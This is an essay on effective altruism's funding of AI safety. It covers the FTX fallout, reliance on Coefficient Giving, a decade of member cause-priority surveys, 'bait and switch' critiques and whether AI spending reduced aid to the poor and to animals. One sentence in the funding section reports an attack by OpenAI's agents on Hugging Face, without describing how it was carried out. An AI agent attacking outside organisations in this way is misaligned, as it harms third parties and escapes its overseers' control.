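The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about the FTX crisis soon after it began. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and nearly a third said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. Most were still satisfied overall, but people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer, so the survey probably understated the damage.

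The name "effective altruism" became a burden among wealthy donors and in the AI industry. Tuna told Forbes India that she preferred to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Berger told Smith that the label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many "reputational hits", though he still agreed with the movement's aim.

AI safety still seems to rely heavily on one funder, although Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that researches wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one. Open Philanthropy provided 57% of the money from the three main funds in 2023. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it provided nearly three-quarters of the money from a longer list of funders in 2025. The lists are not strictly comparable, but adding more funders to the second one should have lowered Coefficient's share.

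Individual organisations often depend more on Coefficient than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI lists about $48 million from Coefficient since 2022, compared with $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $600,000 from Tallinn himself. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Berger said that this kind of safety organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

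Depending on Moskovitz and Tuna is safer in one important way than depending on Bankman-Fried was, because their foundation has a large endowment. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in late 2025, according to Forbes India, and Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. The Future Fund had no such endowment and relied on FTX and its founder for money. A fall in the stock market might shrink Good Ventures' endowment, but it would be very unlikely to wipe it out within a week.

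But the couple could still change their minds. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several smaller causes that Open Philanthropy's staff had been funding, and other charities could lose their funding the same way, no matter how much money the foundation has. Coefficient has tried to attract other donors, and its team for working with them grew from two people to ten between the end of 2024 and early 2026. Berger said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", though it was already playing one in AI safety.

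### Did the fraud discredit the ideas?

Many critics thought Bankman-Fried had followed the movement's reasoning to its conclusion. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (51% of two worlds). After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 worlds, but there is only about a 1 in 840 chance that anything is left. Someone who thinks this way might also gamble with other people's deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarian ethics.

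On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill replied that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and he quoted earlier warnings against it by himself, Ord and Karnofsky. Two months earlier, Karnofsky had written that trying to maximise any one thing is dangerous, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation and ordinary decency. The fraud was a disaster even in expected-value terms, since it hurt customers, left charities with debts and damaged the causes Bankman-Fried claimed to support.

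It is also unclear how sincere Bankman-Fried was. Days after the collapse, he told a journalist in private messages, which she then published, that much of his talk about ethics had been a game people play to be liked. If so, the movement's failing was trusting a dishonest man rather than teaching him to be dishonest. Ellison's testimony suggests that he did believe some of what he said about ethics. The published warnings show that the movement had objections to this kind of reasoning, but they evidently did little to restrain one of its most celebrated members.

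The fraud at FTX doesn't affect the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or whether a particular line of research would help prevent one. Bankman-Fried also gave money for pandemic preparedness, and his crimes didn't make pandemics less dangerous. But donors to AI safety rely heavily on the judgement of people who know the field. Some of those people had vouched for Bankman-Fried, which is a reason to trust their judgement of people and institutions less, though only a little, because professional investors who had put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX also missed the fraud.

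## Did the movement's members choose this priority, or did its leaders and funders?

Most effective altruists had no say in how Moskovitz and Tuna or Bankman-Fried gave their money away. But since 2014 people in the movement have regularly surveyed its members about which causes deserve support, so the members' opinions can be compared with what the main organisations did. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first on its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, but the members did not rate AI as highly as global poverty until 2024.

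### Ten years of surveys

The first survey, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, listed ten causes and let people tick as many as they liked. Of the 813 who considered themselves members, 579 ticked poverty and 332 ticked AI risk, which came fifth. More than half ticked at least one of AI risk, other existential risks and the far future.

These figures probably exaggerate the support for AI safety. LessWrong promoted the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can did not email it to its members. Gregory Lewis, commenting on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, the post by .impact and Charity Science that announced the results, compared this to surveying Oxford's Christians through whichever churches agree to help. If the Catholic priest is keen and the evangelical pastor declines, Oxford will seem full of Catholics. Lewis wouldn't have been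 surprised if the survey had over-represented LessWrong readers by only 5 to 10%, or by a factor of three. If it was a factor of three, people who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong would make up about 13% of the movement, not 31% as in the survey.

From 2015 the organisers asked people to rate each cause on a scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority.

| Survey | Question | Global poverty | AI risk |
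|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Tick every cause you support | First, with 71% | Fifth, with 41% |
| 2015 | Rate each cause | First; top priority for 37% | Top priority for 9.4% at most |
| 2017 | Rate each cause | First; top priority for 41% | Third; top priority for 16% |
| 2018 | Rate each cause | First; top or near-top priority for 65% | Second |
| 2019 | Rate each cause | First | Third, slightly behind climate change |
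| 2022 | Rate each cause | Among the two highest | Among the two highest |
| 2024 | Rate each cause | Level with AI; top priority for 30% | Level with poverty; top priority for 35% |

Support for AI safety did not collapse between 2014 and 2015. Many people would tick a cause as one they support but not call it the most important. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covers 2,352 members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the new respondents may also have had different views. The later ratings are easier to compare, although the organisers changed the list of causes over the years. People could give the highest rating to more than one cause, so the shares for 2024 add up to more than 100%.

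*EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reports that the share of members who wanted no resources to go to AI had fallen from about 16% to 6% since the previous survey (there was no survey in 2016). Of the roughly 1,470 people who answered the question about causes in 2017, 601 called poverty the top priority and 237 chose AI. One reader objected that the survey counted AI separately from other dangers to the far future but treated health, education and income as a single cause, poverty. The reader was looking at a replacement graph on which the combined far-future causes appeared to beat poverty, but the organisers had posted the wrong graph. In the correct figures, AI and the other far-future dangers total 387, still well below the 601 for poverty.

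Support for AI safety varied with where members lived and which online communities they belonged to. In 2017, 63% of members in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. The next year, global poverty was the only cause with a median rating above the middle of the scale, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Cause Selection*. But LessWrong members rated AI substantially higher than other respondents did, as did members of the movement's Facebook group, who made up more than half of the sample.

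Global poverty was still the most common top priority in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, but by 2022 AI had caught up or nearly caught up. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* lists the two as that year's highest-rated causes, with biosecurity close behind. The 2024 survey drew about 1,850 answers. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that about 70% of respondents put AI in the top two categories and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty. Only AI and animal welfare had gained support since 2022.

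Highly engaged members disagreed with less engaged ones about how to divide the movement's resources. In 2024, less engaged respondents wanted 46% to go to helping people in the near term and 30% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks. Highly engaged respondents wanted 30% for people in the near term and 39% for longtermist causes. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, sex or student status did. This doesn't establish whether the engagement or the priorities came first. People may come to care about AI by spending time with others in the movement, or those who already care about it may get more involved because they find more jobs and events there that interest them.

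Comparable figures for leaders are harder to find. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covers people from the movement's main organisations, but only 25 people took part. How those organisations used their staff and money is better evidence of their leaders' priorities.

### What the organisations did

80,000 Hours first became known for recommending "earning to give", as William MacAskill advised the young Bankman-Fried to do. By 2022 its top recommended careers were in AI research and policy, biosecurity, forecasting and building the movement itself, according to *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023). In 2025 it made advanced AI its main focus. A student who came to 80,000 Hours with no cause in mind was therefore likely to hear a lot about AI, years before most members rated it as highly as 80,000 Hours did.

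The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured recruitment as a funnel, in which many people entered at the top after reading a book or watching a talk, and a few came out at the bottom as committed members who chose their careers accordingly. Until about 2016 the centre concentrated on the top, and its best-known material was about poverty. By 2018 it worked mostly on the bottom. Its staff thought that mass publicity had attracted people with an oversimplified idea of the movement, for example that it was only about giving to GiveWell's charities.

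The centre also produced the syllabuses for university groups' introductory courses. Gleiberman, who studied the movement as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, noticed that these courses encouraged students to question their intuitions and take unusual ideas seriously. She thought this prepared them to accept a particular set of unusual ideas. Newer introductory material usually covers climate change, nuclear war and pandemics before AI. Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on effective altruism or longtermism.

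The movement's conferences changed too, with the centre devoting its Bay Area conference in early 2024 to global catastrophic risks. After more than 25 conversations around that time, mostly with senior people in the field, Todd (2024) described a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*. Some were new to the subject, and others had moved from different work. Rethink Priorities, which runs the surveys, was itself starting an AI policy think tank.

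From about 2016, as leaders became more open about putting AI first, some members complained on the movement's forum that the main organisations were dictating priorities that ordinary members did not share. Surveys from the time support the complaint. In 2017, poverty was still the first choice of more than twice as many respondents as AI.

### "Bait and switch"

Critics also accused the movement of using malaria nets to recruit people and then steering them towards AI. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, which relies on Gleiberman's research, claims that the movement's leaders planned this openly on old internet forums while the movement was small.

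Gleiberman found several posts that support the charge. In 2011 a high-school student on the utilitarian forum Felicifia said that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly right, and that the public side should talk about lives saved while committed members could hear about existential risk. The organisation could then direct resources to existential risk if an excellent opportunity arose, the leader wrote. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for drawing people towards existential risk, "the actual plot". In 2015 he argued that AI should not be the movement's public face, because sending money to Africa was the only thing people would immediately recognise as good. Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety, agreed that its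 supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

Some members had noticed this. A former employee of one of the movement's organisations wrote anonymously in 2017 that colleagues described global poverty, with a wink, as "just what we do to get people in the door". The blogger Ozy Brennan complained that people who gave only to MIRI filled introductory articles with examples about poverty. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was quite happy to find that the movement's core cared most about the far future. But he was uneasy that newcomers heard something so different, and thought the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

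Other members told the same story without feeling cheated. One, who had come for GiveWell's top charities and took several years to accept the case for existential risk, "never felt duped" and thought willingness to change causes had always been part of effective altruism. Another said many people had come to longtermism through an initial interest in poverty.

By 2019, *EA Hub*, a site for organisers, had a guide advising them to begin with familiar causes but to mention AI as well, so that nobody would come to a meeting expecting to hear about malaria nets and feel misled. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had suggested a different compromise in 2016, which was to talk more about subjects such as biosecurity that were less obvious than nets but less strange than AI.

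The movement's spending also complicates the charge of bait and switch. *EA Is More Than Longtermism* points out that Open Philanthropy supplied about 60% of the movement's funds in 2021 and had by then spent more on global health and development than on everything else combined. In an ordinary bait and switch, customers can't buy what was advertised, but GiveWell never stopped recommending nets, and anyone who joined to support them could go on doing so. The charge better fits the experience of students who asked a local group how to do good and found that the organisers had already settled on an answer. Sam Hilton, who had organised such groups, reported hearing that concern in 2020.

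Some members felt the movement had changed even if its grants had not. In the forum thread *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*, one commenter thought poor explanations had caused "a lot of understandable confusion and anger". Another agreed that the overall tone was different, but asked what was stopping people who wanted to run randomised trials from continuing.

### Was AI there from the start?

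Gleiberman argues that AI was the leaders' real interest from the start, and that they kept it out of their public message. Her claim goes further than those of most critics and contradicts the usual account, in which effective altruists began with global poverty and drifted towards AI when they encountered Nick Bostrom's ideas and Silicon Valley's money. She read 4,836 publicly available texts by members and organisations, and traced old versions of websites.

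In her account, vague language made this possible. "Doing good" could mean buying nets or preventing extinction. The public took "impartiality" to mean caring about people however far away they lived, while committed members took it to include people however far in the future. Accepting the first meaning made it easier for newcomers to accept the second. The fifteen finalists among the names the founders considered in 2011 included some very broad ones, such as "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network", according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023).

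Gleiberman has good evidence about several of the founders. Toby Ord has written that Bostrom introduced him to existential risk on the day they met, in 2003. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. Nick Beckstead was already writing about existential risk in 2010, the year he helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, but he spoke to journalists about poverty. MacAskill wrote approvingly in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and often came to accept the arguments for reducing existential risk. Ten years later he told readers that he had taken a long time to accept longtermism. Both statements can be true, since a person can approve of a cause long before thinking it the most important, but the later one alone would not show readers how early the subject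 came up.

The public record from 2009 to 2014 doesn't support the rest of her argument. She traces the movement to two organisations, GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell, published a long attack on the Singularity Institute in 2012 and did not advocate funding work on AI risk until years later, so he was very unlikely to have been hiding a plan to fund it. Members of Giving What We Can at first promised to give to organisations fighting poverty in developing countries. The pseudonymous leader on Felicifia estimated that only 10 to 15% of the general membership was heavily interested in existential risk, so for most members the organisation's purpose was to fight poverty.

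People who looked closely could also see the movement's interest in AI. MacAskill discussed existential risk publicly on LessWrong. MIRI's staff attended the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, and the organisers of the 2014 survey put AI on their list of causes. They expected roughly equal support for poverty, animals, the far future and work on effective giving itself, because a well-known LessWrong post had named these as the movement's four areas. They were surprised by how far ahead poverty was. Even Peter Singer's popular 2015 book closed with a chapter on existential risk and MIRI, though he presented it as something the more philosophical members liked to discuss.

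Gleiberman herself says AI was "hidden in plain sight", and that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. The posts she quotes show that some influential members wanted to keep quiet about AI in public and that others thought this dishonest. They don't show how common either view was, because she selected them. She is probably right that people who knew the movement only from newspapers and talks got a misleading picture of what its leaders cared about.

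### Why did opinion move?

Members' opinions eventually moved towards their leaders', possibly because arguments persuaded them. If so, the people who met the arguments first should have changed first, and members should have moved towards AI after joining. Ord and Beckstead fit the first prediction, since both knew Bostrom's work years before AI safety had much money. Rethink Charity found that, by 2019, 42% of members had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future. Nearly a quarter of all members had therefore made each move, though not necessarily the same quarter.

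The philosophical argument about future generations doesn't seem to explain the most recent rise in support for AI safety. Between 2022 and 2024 members agreed slightly less with the statement that the very long-term future matters most, yet they rated AI higher. One reader of the 2024 results suggested that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it without thinking about distant generations. The survey's organisers replied that people who rated AI highly still wanted to give almost twice as much to longtermist causes as other people did. So the long-term argument may still affect who supports AI safety, even if it didn't cause the latest increase.

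Progress in AI is a better explanation for that increase. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2024 the ratings for AI had gone up while those for biosecurity and nuclear security had gone down, as we would expect if advances in AI had changed people's minds. The fall may have had other causes, such as fading memories of Covid. Progress in AI also can't explain why some of the movement's founders were worried about extinction before 2010, when AI systems could do very little.

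Funding might also have changed members' opinions. If so, support for AI safety should have risen after Open Philanthropy made it a focus in 2016, and fallen when money became scarce. Opposition to spending on AI did fall sharply between the 2015 and 2017 surveys. But *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference came shortly before Open Philanthropy's decision, and they could explain the drop about as well as funding could. Later events fit the funding explanation badly. FTX's collapse left less money for AI safety, but members went on rating it higher. Global health lost its lead even though the movement's largest funder was spending more on it than on AI.

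Money could still have changed the movement's priorities more slowly, by affecting who joined and who stayed. Grants paid for courses, conferences and jobs, and people who cared about AI had more of these to choose from. The last explanation is turnover, in which supporters of AI safety replaced supporters of poverty relief and few individuals changed their minds. Gleiberman thinks many who objected to the focus on AI have drifted away since about 2018. People who left were unlikely to fill in later surveys, so their departure would raise AI's average rating even if nobody changed their mind.

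Turnover can't be the whole explanation, because so many members reported changing causes. But those reports come only from people who stayed, so they probably exaggerate the effect of persuasion. Rethink Charity acknowledged in 2019 that it could not distinguish changed minds from changed membership or uneven sampling without following the same people from year to year.

The order of events suggests that leaders chose the priority and members came to share it later. Several founders were interested in existential risk before 2010, and the largest funder and 80,000 Hours ranked AI at or near the top in 2016, but the average member didn't rate it as highly as poverty until 2024. Members may still have judged the question for themselves, since they had heard the leaders' arguments for years and AI systems were becoming much more capable over the same period.

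### Should AI safety leave the movement?

Some people who work on AI safety no longer want to belong to effective altruism. *The Soul of EA Is in Trouble* describes "a tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves simply "people working on AI safety". By the essay's account, they think effective altruism led them to the right problem but they no longer need it, and its unusual moral philosophy gets in the way of building large organisations and political alliances. The author worries that they will stop comparing causes and lose touch with their original reasons for wanting to do good.

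*Effective altruism is no longer the right name* makes a practical case for separating longtermism from global health and animal charity. Most people already want to avoid extinction, but the movement tries to persuade them with unfamiliar arguments about the far future. People who might give to global health or animal charities lose interest when they hear about the focus on longtermism. On this view, both sides lose supporters by sharing a name. The journalist Matt Yglesias had reported that some influential people were trying to use only the initials "EA", which the essay considered a poor solution.

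Poverty charities might lose more than they gained if AI supporters left the movement. Many donors and volunteers for other causes learned to compare charities through the same groups and conferences as people who now work on AI. Those groups would lose some of their most active members, although the remaining members would have more influence over what newcomers heard. AI safety would lose a source of recruits, but it depends on the movement less than it used to, because people now hear about the dangers of AI from the news.

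While 80,000 Hours has turned towards AI, the Centre for Effective Altruism has committed to promoting the movement's principles rather than any one cause, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the centre's 2025–26 strategy. This leaves room for people who care about malaria or farm animals, but members would still have to agree on how much attention each cause should get.

A split would also make future surveys misleading. The organisers count only people who consider themselves effective altruists, so if AI safety workers stop using the name, support for AI safety could fall in the results even if nobody has changed their mind.

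## Does money for AI safety come at the expense of the poor and of animals?

In August 2015 Vox published an article by Dylan Matthews about a weekend conference of effective altruists at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. The article brought the movement's dispute over AI to a wide audience for the first time. Matthews had written before about people who took well-paid jobs to give more to health charities, and he still thought of effective altruists mainly as people who bought bed nets and campaigned for hens. He recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* that most of his conversations at the conference were about AI. The main panel included Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares.

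Several people there told Matthews that world poverty was a "rounding error" compared with extinction. Boing Boing (2015) quotes the arithmetic he heard. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, the total could reach 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion would make up 0.0036% of it. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints Matthews's objection that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

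He also suspected that the movement was serving its own members. He wrote that computer science graduates had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his complaint that the movement's ideas increasingly "reflect the class position and interests" of its members.

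### The replies of 2015

Scott Alexander answered twice within days. In Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he argued that AI seemed to dominate the conference only because everyone else ignored it. Of the 813 effective altruists in the 2014 survey, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He estimated that the world spent less than $5 million a year on AI risk and about $50 billion on global poverty. He said that people who urged donors to choose AI probably meant that it should get more than one ten-thousandth of the money.

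Alexander was right about the sums, but he had not been at the conference, and one of his readers pointed out that "taking over" refers to a trend, not a current amount. Matthews was right about the trend, as AI's share of Open Philanthropy's money later grew from about an eighth to an expected half in 2026.

In his other reply, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that Matthews's concern for animals was open to the same objection, since anyone could ask how he dared to worry about chickens while millions of families struggled on the minimum wage. Effective altruists had agreed to take strange conclusions seriously when the numbers supported them, and Alexander thought a movement that dropped AI safety for being strange would have little defence if someone wanted it to stop helping chickens.

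Ryan Carey complained in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that people worried about AI could not escape criticism, because critics called them self-serving if they were computer scientists and ignorant if they were not. Robert Wiblin added in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* that the first people to worry had more often been mathematicians and philosophers than computer scientists. He himself had been studying genetics and economics.

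Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they wrote that dismissing the suffering of poor people "is not defensible" and that those who put AI first were a minority. They also noted that just before the AI panel, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year in Google donations to education, development and renewable energy.

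In April 2026 Matthews withdrew his main criticism. He had dismissed AI partly because computer scientists, banks and insurers didn't seem alarmed, and he now thought those institutions had been bad at predicting it. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. By then he worked for Coefficient Giving, though not on AI. His retraction is about the importance of the technology and does not revisit whether the poor and animals lost anything.

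### Singer's objection

Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child persuaded many effective altruists that distance doesn't matter morally, and longtermists say the same about time. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer warned against going further and making extinction the overriding concern. He wrote that this view makes present problems "shrink" to "almost nothing" and seems to justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He did not accuse longtermists of planning atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name.

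Singer wanted people to reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also help those alive now or soon to be born. In the version of his essay that The Kathmandu Post published as *The hinge of history* (2021), he argued that if this is the decisive moment in human history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to move things in the right direction. If this isn't the decisive moment, the help will still have been worth giving.

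The second half of this is hard to dispute, but the first half needs an argument that Singer doesn't supply. It would be a surprising coincidence if schools and bed nets were also among the best protections against dangerous AI. Singer found the case for watching for asteroids fairly convincing because astronomers can look for them and engineers can work out how to deflect one, though neither job does much for the poor.

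A stronger version of the objection is that, even if future people matter, a donor needs better grounds than a guess before passing over someone who can certainly be helped. A child who could have lived dies of malaria because a donor preferred a project that will quite possibly achieve nothing. Her parents had no say in the choice. The people who made it live mostly in rich countries, and some of them enjoy thinking about AI or earn their living from it. If they have guessed wrong, they will probably never find out.

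Critics outside the movement put more weight on who holds the money. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, traces the growth of the idea and its funding, from a modest Oxford enterprise to groups directing over $400 million a year, with tens of billions more in pledges. The donors' wealth and interest in the subject are reasons to examine their reasoning closely, but can't show that it is wrong.

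### People alive now

Supporters of AI safety answer that the poor would also die in a catastrophe. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI safety rather speculative long-termism* (2019) argues against Singer that donors should support AI safety even if this takes money from the Against Malaria Foundation, because the risk is high enough to take seriously. Carey made the same point in 2015. The loss of everyone alive would be terrible even without counting their descendants, and people who do count descendants needn't count them equally. If each future person matters a tenth as much as a living one, a dozen future generations of the same size together outweigh the present one.

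The choice is then between two ways of protecting the same people, rather than between real people and imaginary ones. But the comparison still depends on rough guesses about the danger and how much of it money can remove. Bed nets also remain worthwhile even if the risk from AI is serious. Suppose a net saves a small child who would otherwise live sixty more years, and there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in twenty years. That risk takes an expected four years off the sixty, so the net is still worth about 93% of what it would be without the risk.

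The answer also does little for farm animals, whose lives under human ownership are mostly bad. One reader asked Carey why someone who cares only about pleasure and suffering should want humanity to survive if people cause more suffering than happiness. Carey replied that handing the world to a machine can't be undone, so the values it starts with, good or bad for animals, may be permanent. That gives people who care about hens a reason to want the transition handled carefully, though the argument depends on more guesses than the case for a campaign against cages does.

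### Splitting the money

Open Philanthropy's staff spent money without first settling these disputes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a "worldview" as a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview that he and his colleagues found highly plausible.

Suppose a donor has $100 million and is unsure which of two views is right. On both views, a dollar for health does one unit of good. A dollar for AI safety does 1,000 units on the first view, which she gives a 20% chance of being right, and none on the second.

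- **Maximising.** A dollar for AI has an expected value of 200 units (20% of 1,000), so all $100 million goes to AI. The expected total is 20 billion units, with an 80% chance of nothing. She would decide the same way at any probability above 0.1%.
- **Splitting by credence.** AI gets $20 million, in line with its 20% chance, and health gets $80 million. The expected total is about 4.1 billion units, of which 80 million are safe whichever outlook is right.

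Splitting therefore gives up about four-fifths of the expected good. Karnofsky defended it mainly by pointing to diminishing returns. He guessed that for a cause like AI safety, past a certain point, ten times the money would do only twice the good. At that rate, raising the AI budget from $20 million to $100 million would multiply the good by about 1.6, not five. In the example, putting everything into AI would still produce about 6.5 billion units, far more than the split.

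But if a dollar for AI does only ten times the good of a dollar for health on the favourable outlook, splitting the $100 million does more good. The split yields 120 million units, while spending it all on AI yields about 65 million. Karnofsky thought diversification made sense between worldviews of roughly similar expected value, but he acknowledged that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly similar, so his conclusion depends on rejecting multiples like 1,000.

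He had another argument, which works even if good cannot be measured in the same unit across outlooks. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to use a fortune before knowing which of them would receive it. They might promise that whoever got it would spend some of it on what each of the others cares about. With Karnofsky's diminishing returns, a rich donor who kept only a tenth of the money for her favourite cause would lose half the good she could have done there, and everyone else would gain far more than if she had kept it all. There were also practical reasons to spread the money, since an organisation with staff in several fields can change direction when its leaders change their minds and has a better chance of seeing at least one of its long shots succeed.

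The same reasoning keeps animal charities from getting all the money. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, the campaigns provided the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent, while the Against Malaria Foundation provided a year of human life for $100. Even if a donor values a human year a hundred times as much as a hen's, the campaigns do a hundred times as much good per dollar. They are worth nothing to a donor who thinks hens don't matter, and hardly any view of how much hens matter makes the two causes about equal.

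The size of each share is much harder to justify than the decision to divide the money. The 20% is a guess, and splitting by credence ignores how much is at stake. At that credence, AI would get $20 million whether a dollar spent on it did 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on health, or half as much. Karnofsky said in 2016 that he had no detailed framework, and that diversifying did not mean dividing the money evenly. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), he suggested weighing each worldview's credence, the total value at stake and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. Each of these needs another judgement, so an outsider could not work out from the principle whether AI should receive an eighth of the money or half.

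Karnofsky did not recommend any of this to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. A donor that small won't exhaust the good opportunities in one cause, and every dollar she gives to a research institute is one she can't give for bed nets.

### Did the poor receive less?

People who say that AI safety takes money from the poor may mean either that giving to the poor fell or that it grew less than it could have. Judging by the figures, the answer depends on which they mean.

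| Year | Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety | GiveWell's grants, from all its donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $418 million |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | about $1 billion |

Giving through GiveWell did not fall in these years. By the end of 2025, Coefficient had given over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and roughly $700 million to AI safety. The need grew because governments cut aid in 2025, and GiveWell expected the effects to get worse. Those cuts had nothing to do with AI safety donors, but they meant that each dollar given elsewhere could have done more for the poor.

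In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell for that year to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. Part of this money went to a $276 million grant for bed nets in Congo, the largest grant Coefficient had ever made. Coefficient supplied $212 million of the grant and GiveWell supplied the rest.

It is much more likely that health giving grew less than it could have. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI more than doubled, while GiveWell's grants rose by about 5%. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its letter for that year that the staff still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Until July 2026 they generally expected a health grant to save a year of healthy life for about $50. They then began accepting $100, so they could have paid earlier for programmes that cost between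 those two amounts, but did not.

At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved, the $351 million committed to AI in 2025 would have saved about 64,000 people. That is the most critics can fairly claim, because the cost of saving a life rises as the best programmes become fully funded, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna might have kept some of the money invested or given it to something else if they had not spent it on AI.

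Expectations about AI also contributed to the 2026 increase in funding for the poor. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the staff expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years, most of it dependent on very volatile assets. They wanted to save lives while it was still cheap and help charities grow in time to use the later money. A secondary reason was that advanced AI, if it went well, might make the world so much richer that fewer people would need help, which made health money more useful now.

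The increase may not last, and Coefficient Giving called it a one-off surge. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that the expected money could be low or zero. Some of the increase may also replace other gifts, since GiveWell has begun to fund less cost-effective programmes and donors who dislike that may give elsewhere.

Some effective altruists made the opposite objection. Dalva wrote in *Eric Dalva's quick takes* that the $1 billion would do far more good over ten years in AI, biosecurity or defending American democracy. Someone replied that the funder had so much more to give that the commitment might not reduce funding for those causes. If that is right, it also weakens the complaint that AI takes money from the poor, but only while the funder has more money than good projects to spend it on.

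There is less evidence about animals. Berger says Coefficient's grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, and he wrote in March 2026 that nearly all of its funds had higher budgets that year. But around half the money was going to AI and $1 billion to GiveWell, so farm animal grants had to share the rest with housing, scientific research and everything else.

### Did people and attention move?

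Attention clearly shifted towards AI at 80,000 Hours, at some of the movement's conferences, and among people who had spent their careers on other causes. Berger worked mainly on global health and wellbeing for most of his time at Coefficient, and at first doubted that AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He now considers continued rapid AI progress the most likely future.

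Whether this took workers away from helping the poor depends on what they would have done otherwise. Matthews names three people he met in 2015 who went on to do influential work on AI. Chris Olah was at Google, Amanda Askell was writing a doctorate in philosophy and Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal, so none of them left a job helping the poor. The same is probably true of many who came through MATS, which began as a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient's staff first funded it with $250,000 in 2019, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. The loss is more likely among students who joined the movement with no cause in mind and might have gone into global health if the movement's advisers had still been recommending it.

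Experienced grantmakers' time is also scarce, and money can't replace it quickly. One of Coefficient's reasons for sending $1 billion through GiveWell was that it required very little administrative work from Coefficient itself. AI safety takes more of its staff's time because they often have to find a founder and help build an organisation before there is anything to fund.

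## What do outside critics say the money has done to AI research and policy?

Critics outside effective altruism care more about the effects of the money than about the causes its donors passed over. Researchers in AI ethics say it drew attention away from people AI already harms and helped start the race to build the AI systems the donors fear. Sociologists describe a close community that trains, funds and hires its own experts. In Washington, critics on the left and the right say donors bought influence over the law.

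### Has it distracted people from present harms?

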